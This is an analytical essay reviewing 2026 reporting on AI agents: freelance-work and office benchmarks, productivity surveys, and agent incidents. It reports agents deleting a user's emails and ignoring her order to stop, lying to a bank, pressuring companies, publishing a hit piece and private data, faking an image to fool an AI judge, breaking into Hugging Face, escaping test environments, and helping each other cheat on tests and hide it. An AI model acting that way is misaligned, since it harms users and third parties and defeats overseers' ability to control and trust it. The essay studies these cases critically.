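The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, though agreement is easy when nearly all the work is bad. Manus, an agent from a Chinese start-up, scored highest, at 2.5 percent, or six projects. ChatGPT Agent scored 1.3 percent. Evaluators judged about 46 percent of all the agents' deliverables to be of poor quality and found corrupted files in nearly 18 percent. In one typical failure, an agent produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were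 mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data visualizations.

Landymore, not Tangermann, wrote Futurism's article on the index, *A New Paper Tested AI’s Ability to Do Actual Online Freelance Work*. He called the results "damning" and reported the automation rates correctly. He wrote that the agents made just $1,810 out of a possible $143,991, whereas the paper gives $1,720 for Manus, the highest earner. Either figure is a little over 1 percent of the total. He left out the paper's other main finding, that newer models generally produced better work than older ones even when both failed.

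| When | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest comes from Scale Labs' leaderboard, where GPT-6 Astra is second with 20.83 percent. The difference is one project out of 240. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. Thirty-five successes out of 218 make 16.1 percent, and three more among the remaining 22 would give the later figure of 15.8 percent.

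Better models explain only part of the rise. By July, the researchers were also giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized its work until it improved. They allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, not far below the median human cost of $200. An employer could use the same set-up, though, so the gain is real.

The researchers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from the human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was badly misshapen. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to catch this.

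The agents' success rate didn't fall on jobs that take people longer, although longer jobs should fail more often if errors compound over many steps. Hours of human work are evidently a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong. A model may take minutes to make a digital painting that would take a person days, yet may be unable to transcribe a short piece of music.

### How agents can pass a quarter of one test and 70 percent of another

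By late 2026, scores on tests of office work varied widely. In July, a University of California, Berkeley test covered more than 1,500 professional tasks, and every model passed fewer than a quarter of them. In ORGWorld, which simulates workdays, Claude Fable 5.2 had a completion rate of 69.6 percent. Fable 5.2 is newer than the models available in July, which may account for some of the gap. But scores can differ this much even between models of about the same age, because they depend heavily on the tasks and the scoring.

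The effect of scoring is easiest to see in a test from October. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, had professionals in healthcare and finance write 130 tasks that would take a person about two working days each. A typical healthcare task has about 48 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7 percent of the healthcare attempts and 23.9 percent of the finance ones. Suppose that an agent meets each criterion 97 percent of the time, and that the criteria are independent of each other. Its chance of passing is then

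0.97⁴⁸ ≈ 0.23

A grader who gave a point for each criterion would give this agent 97 percent. Real criteria aren't independent, since one wrong number can make an agent fail several of them, so Opus 5.5's share of points could well be lower. But an agent can do most of a job well and still fail three times out of four.

At the other extreme, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) covers 615 questions about business cases and gives credit for each part of a good answer. The leading model scored about 88 percent, partly because of this generous marking and partly because the questions are much more self-contained than two days of work in a hospital or a bank.

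*ShellBench* (2026) mentions APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks whose results include the chance that an agent succeeds in all of eight attempts. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would do so only 43 percent of the time. This strict standard is sensible for a job that must be done every week.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. *JobBench* (2026) consists of duties that workers said they would like to hand over to AI, and the best agent reached 45.9 percent. The Remote Labor Index has a lot of design, video and 3D work, but it excludes back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a browser. That probably lowers the agents' scores, since they are good at programming. The index also excludes jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which probably raises the scores. In *What do “economic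 value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded that even high scores on such tests wouldn't show that agents could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

The score that matters to an employer depends on who deals with the mistakes. An agent that meets 97 percent of the criteria may be good value if an accountant reviews everything it produces. Without that review, the 24 percent is the relevant figure. Even an accountant may struggle with some of the errors that Finley and colleagues describe. The agents they tested accepted premises that the documents contradicted, much as Devin did with Railway, and then carried a wrong figure through an otherwise consistent analysis.

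## Tangermann on agents in 2026: leaks, begging and weak returns

In January 2025, Tangermann complained that Devin couldn't do its job. By the autumn of 2026, he was also writing about agents that did things nobody wanted, such as emailing strangers to ask for money or posting a man's bank balances at work. His articles about the workplace had changed too. In one, he describes a company where a coding agent does everything, and he presents that as the problem.

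### Executives who saw no effect

On 25 August, *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on a survey of business leaders. Over 90 percent said that AI had no impact on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent said the same of labour productivity. Tangermann concluded that AI tools were, at least so far, a "ludicrously expensive distraction".

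The figures come from *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues that the National Bureau of Economic Research released in February 2026. It reports a careful survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Tangermann introduced it with "most recently", although the answers were at least six months old. The question also covers AI of every kind over the previous three years, and hardly anyone sold agents at the start of that period. A firm that started using coding agents in late 2025 could truthfully have reported no effect.

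The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the following three years. A gain that size would matter a great deal to a national economy, but few executives could distinguish it from the effects of everything else that affects their own firm.

The second half of Tangermann's headline, "So Layoffs Will Continue", doesn't fit the survey well. If over 90 percent of executives saw no effect on employment, few of their firms can have cut jobs because of AI. Tangermann's source for the layoffs was a separate article by Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, who found that share prices on average barely moved when companies announced such cuts. Ma argued, perhaps rightly, that the cuts make employees resent AI and so make it less useful. But Tangermann wrote as though the executives who saw no gains were the ones firing staff.

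The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues, 2024) combined three trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks, although the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The assistant suggested code as people typed, so it was much less capable than an agent.

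Surveys of users are more recent and more flattering. In a Newsweek opinion piece, *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, Voloshin (2026) cites a McKinsey survey from August 2026 in which 80 percent of respondents said AI had improved their individual productivity. However, people aren't good judges of this. In 2025 METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had saved them 20 percent of their time. The trial is too old and too small to show that today's agents slow people down, but it does show that the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of higher productivity.

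McKinsey also found that only 37 percent credited AI with a positive contribution beyond their own productivity. Such a gap can be real even if nobody is deceiving themselves, and Tangermann's next article about work offers a possible reason.

### Pressing enter

Tangermann's (2026) article of 23 September, *Software Engineer Says AI Is Causing Chaos Among Coders*, centres on a post on X by an anonymous user, v0xium. Half a month into a new job at a big, unnamed company, v0xium wrote that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code made everything there, that engineers at every level were working "12 to 13 hours a day just to press enter", and that nobody was thinking any more. Tangermann connected this to warnings that programmers are losing the ability to write code by hand and that unchecked AI code will contain more errors and security flaws.

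This is very weak evidence. Nobody can check who v0xium is, and two weeks is a short time to judge what every engineer at a big company does. The seven million views show that the post resonated with many people, but they don't make its description more accurate.

The complaint is almost the opposite of the one about Devin twenty months earlier, when Tangermann doubted that an agent could replace an engineer. Here he was passing on a claim that an agent wrote all of a company's code and that its engineers had nothing satisfying left to do.

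v0xium also wrote that producing code was no longer the bottleneck, yet work remained slow. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Say that writing code takes up 30 percent of the time needed for a project, with the rest going to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and waiting for other people. If an agent makes the writing five times as fast, the project takes

0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 5 = 0.76

of the original time, a saving of 24 percent. Even an agent that wrote code instantly would save only 30 percent. If engineers then need longer to review code that none of them understands, some of that saving disappears. Every programmer at such a company could honestly report a huge gain in productivity while the executives saw very little.

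### Agents that ask for $20

Tangermann usually relies on other people's findings, but the evidence for his article of 15 September came from Futurism's own inbox. Over six weeks, the site had received more than a dozen emails from AI agents on iLands, which calls itself a "user-generated agent network". Many offered to write articles for money, while others offered fact-checking or the chance to "name any street on Earth". An agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a preteen child, wrote that it had gone 26 days without an order and that every action reduced its budget of tokens (the units in which AI companies measure and charge for a model's work).

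Tangermann called this begging and objected to the agents playing on readers' pity. Yun's message and picture support him, but the headline goes further than the evidence. A dozen emails in six weeks is two a week, too few to bombard a newsroom that gets many publicity pitches every day. In Yun's case, the claim that agents pretend to be children rests on the picture and a childlike profile, while the subject line of the emails identified the sender as an AI agent.

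The claim that AI "has learned to panhandle" is also misleading. According to the launch announcement from iLands, thinking, communicating and using tools all use up an agent's tokens, and an agent that runs out becomes dormant but keeps its history and assets. That doesn't sound much like death. The company designed this scarcity and promoted it as a way to make every choice matter. Yun didn't need greed or a fear of death to write that email, because iLands had given it a shortage of money and a way to contact people.

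Besides Futurism, iLands agents also emailed DB Pro, which makes a database tool. One agent had found a comment by DB Pro's developer in an online discussion and offered a study of competing products for $20, delivered within 48 hours. The developer couldn't fault the targeting. This was closer to a cold sales pitch than to begging, and it may prove more annoying, because an agent can write a tailored email cheaply but the recipient still has to read it to find out whether it's worth anything.

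Schneier published a similar message from outside iLands in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender introduced itself as a Claude agent with $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Its operator had forbidden it to forge documents or use the operator's identity. Here too, a person had set the goal. Tangermann has good evidence that such emails exist and are unpleasant to receive, but complaints about them should go to the people who send agents out to earn money.

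### Shane Mac's bank balances

Shane Mac, the investor in Tangermann's article of 7 October, was using Grok Bot, a team of agents that Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI had released in August. One of them posted a "monthly financial audit" to his company's Slack under his name. It listed his bank balances, his credit card payments and the cost of a gym he was building in a barn, down to the drains for the septic tank. In the screenshots Tangermann quotes, Mac swears at the bot, which answers "That's on me" and goes to delete the message. The headline describes the channel only as a Slack work channel, but the exchange refers to one for the executive team, so fewer colleagues may have seen the post than the headline suggests.

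Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reported that the leak happened after Mac's agents shared one cloud computer. This sharing is by design. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises the shared computer as a selling point because it lets the bots sign in to a user's tools and keep working while the user is away. Cursor's documentation, *Work with Grok Bot*, warns that files and sign-ins on this computer "aren't isolated per Bot", so a bot set up for household bills may be able to use the sign-ins of one that works in the company Slack.

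InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian news item, instead attributes the post to a mix-up between the names of chats. The two explanations are compatible, since the shared computer would explain how an agent with Mac's bank data could post in his company's Slack, and the mix-up would explain why it chose that channel.

In either case, a request for approval would probably have prevented the leak. SpaceXAI promises in its launch post that bots "only come back when something needs your approval", but a message full of bank balances evidently didn't trigger a request. Mac could have spotted the wrong channel immediately, but he couldn't undo the leak once his colleagues had read the message. The Ukrainian item also describes a shopper who wanted only suggestions for replacing a swimsuit she had returned. Her agent placed an order, paid with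 her refund and skipped the usual confirmation.

Tangermann presents the leak as inevitable and mentions Meta's and OpenAI's poor privacy records. SpaceXAI's own record is more relevant. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported in July that a researcher had caught the company's coding assistant, Grok Build, sending customers' entire code repositories to storage that SpaceXAI controlled. The company said it would delete the data.

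SpaceXAI was meanwhile encouraging people to connect their bank accounts. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise* (2026) reported that in late August Musk urged an X user who was considering it to go ahead: "If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026) reported that on 30 September Musk promoted a new feature that lets Grok Bot search and manage a user's finances through Plaid, a service that links apps to bank accounts. Mac's leak probably happened the next day, though he may have connected his account some other way. Searches turn up no public reply to him from Musk or SpaceXAI. Musk's promise wouldn't help Mac much anyway, since a company can't take back a disclosure the way it can refund a mistaken payment.

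### Do people want a personal agent?

*The AI Industry Has a Major Problem*, Tangermann's article of 1 October, claims that ordinary people don't much need an agent to book their flights or do their shopping, and have no reason to trust the companies that offer one. He wrote it the week OpenAI launched its personal agent, Dots, and shortly after Meta's Muse overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free iPhone app in the United States.

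Muse had passed 3.4 million downloads within weeks, which is awkward for the article, and Tangermann deserves some credit for putting its success in the first sentence. He reasonably answered that Muse might not keep its momentum, because it requires people to change so many habits. A download shows curiosity, and many people will have opened Muse once and never given it a password. Even if every download came from a different American adult, they would make up only a little over 1 percent of American adults, so most people certainly hadn't asked for an agent to run their lives.

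But most people don't use most new products in their first month. Dots was two days old when the article appeared, so its popularity couldn't be evidence for or against his prediction. Searches turn up no later figures for how many people still use Muse, and no usage figures at all for Dots, so it's unclear whether he was right.

Sam Altman has made a similar point about habits, saying on a podcast that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize" (quoted in Wright, *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*, 2026). But Altman was explaining a delay, while Tangermann is suggesting that the demand may not exist. Chatbot adoption supports Altman's view a little. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that almost 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier. That is slower growth than the companies promised,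 though faster than most changes in how people live.

A different weakness in Tangermann's argument about trust is that people often use things they don't trust. In *Grok Bot*, the software developer Michael Tsai (2026) wrote that he didn't trust SpaceXAI or Meta with his data and had been too busy to do much with agents. He still guessed that most people will "throw caution to the wind in order to get results". Mac had done that. If Tsai is right, the leaks will continue because people want agents, and Tangermann's warnings about privacy will matter more than his doubts about demand.

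### Anecdotes and investigations

Popular products generate horror stories even when they rarely go wrong. If Muse harmed one in every 10,000 people who downloaded it, 340 people would have a story to post. Tangermann's article on Muse includes one such story, from a user who claimed that the agent had given his home address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace. Six weeks later, Landymore (2026) repeated the story in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, an article about an investor whose agent had bought him 72 eggs. A reader of both articles could easily conclude that Muse often does this, when both were reporting the same man's claim.

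When the investor demanded an explanation for the eggs, the agent suggested it had misread the line for eggs on his shopping list. He pointed out that the list had no such line, and the agent agreed it had added them for no reason. A language model can produce a plausible confession as easily as a plausible excuse, so an apology in a screenshot, like the one Mac received, is poor evidence of what went wrong.

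Mocking the users doesn't explain much either, since few people are better qualified to use an agent safely than Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent started deleting them anyway and ignored her when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. The agent had worked properly for weeks on a small test inbox, but her instruction seems to have been lost when it compressed her much larger real inbox to fit the model's working memory.

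A single incident can become good evidence if somebody follows it up. That month, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected code from an agent, which then published an article attacking his character. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he could only describe the agent as being "of unknown ownership", but his later posts cover a forensic investigation and the agent's operator coming forward. Nobody seems to have done similar follow-up work on Mac.

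Looking for every case of a fault is better still. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, describes how the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had made public. The images came from developers at over 300 organizations and included customers' billing records. The developers had asked for before-and-after pictures of their changes, but GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach pictures to pull requests, so the agents put them in new public repositories and linked to them. Glow reproduced the behaviour in a lab, which established the cause much more firmly than an apology could. As with Mac, no attacker was involved, and the agents were trying to do what people had asked.

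Glow's count doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many times agents handled such a request safely. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon tested agents in thousands of runs in October 2026, and that the agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of those runs. If each run were independent and agents overstepped as often on everyday tasks as in the test, a user who gave an agent ten tasks would have an 88 percent chance of at least one overstep. Agents probably overstep less often on everyday tasks, and not every overstep does harm.

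The tasks agents are given can matter a lot. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an experiment in which the testing company Vals AI told six assistants to get a refund after the claim deadline had passed. One emailed a politician's office 50 times, another lied to a bank, and one told five companies about an illness in the family to put pressure on them. Devin had also wasted a day on an impossible request, but it had no way to bother anyone else.

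Two cases involving OpenAI's agents are far more serious than anything that happened to Mac. In the summer of 2026, a large group of the agents traded tips and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Harrison Dupré compared that attack with events on the German wiki, where agents had started making edits in May and were soon helping each other cheat on tests and hide it. The agents on the wiki identified themselves as OpenAI's, which proves little by itself. But four researchers also found that dozens of OpenAI IP addresses had visited the site and that the edits then abruptly stopped. The researchers published their findings and invited others to analyse them, while Tangermann had only Mac's side of a conversation.

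In his article on Mac, Tangermann seems to treat the bank balances as a small example of the same problem as the Meta and OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environments, but the problems are probably different. Mac's agent seems to have put a report in the wrong place, and SpaceXAI could prevent most such mistakes by separating the bots' sign-ins and requiring approval before they post. The agents on the wiki, however, were helping each other get around OpenAI's safeguards, and another safeguard may not stop that.
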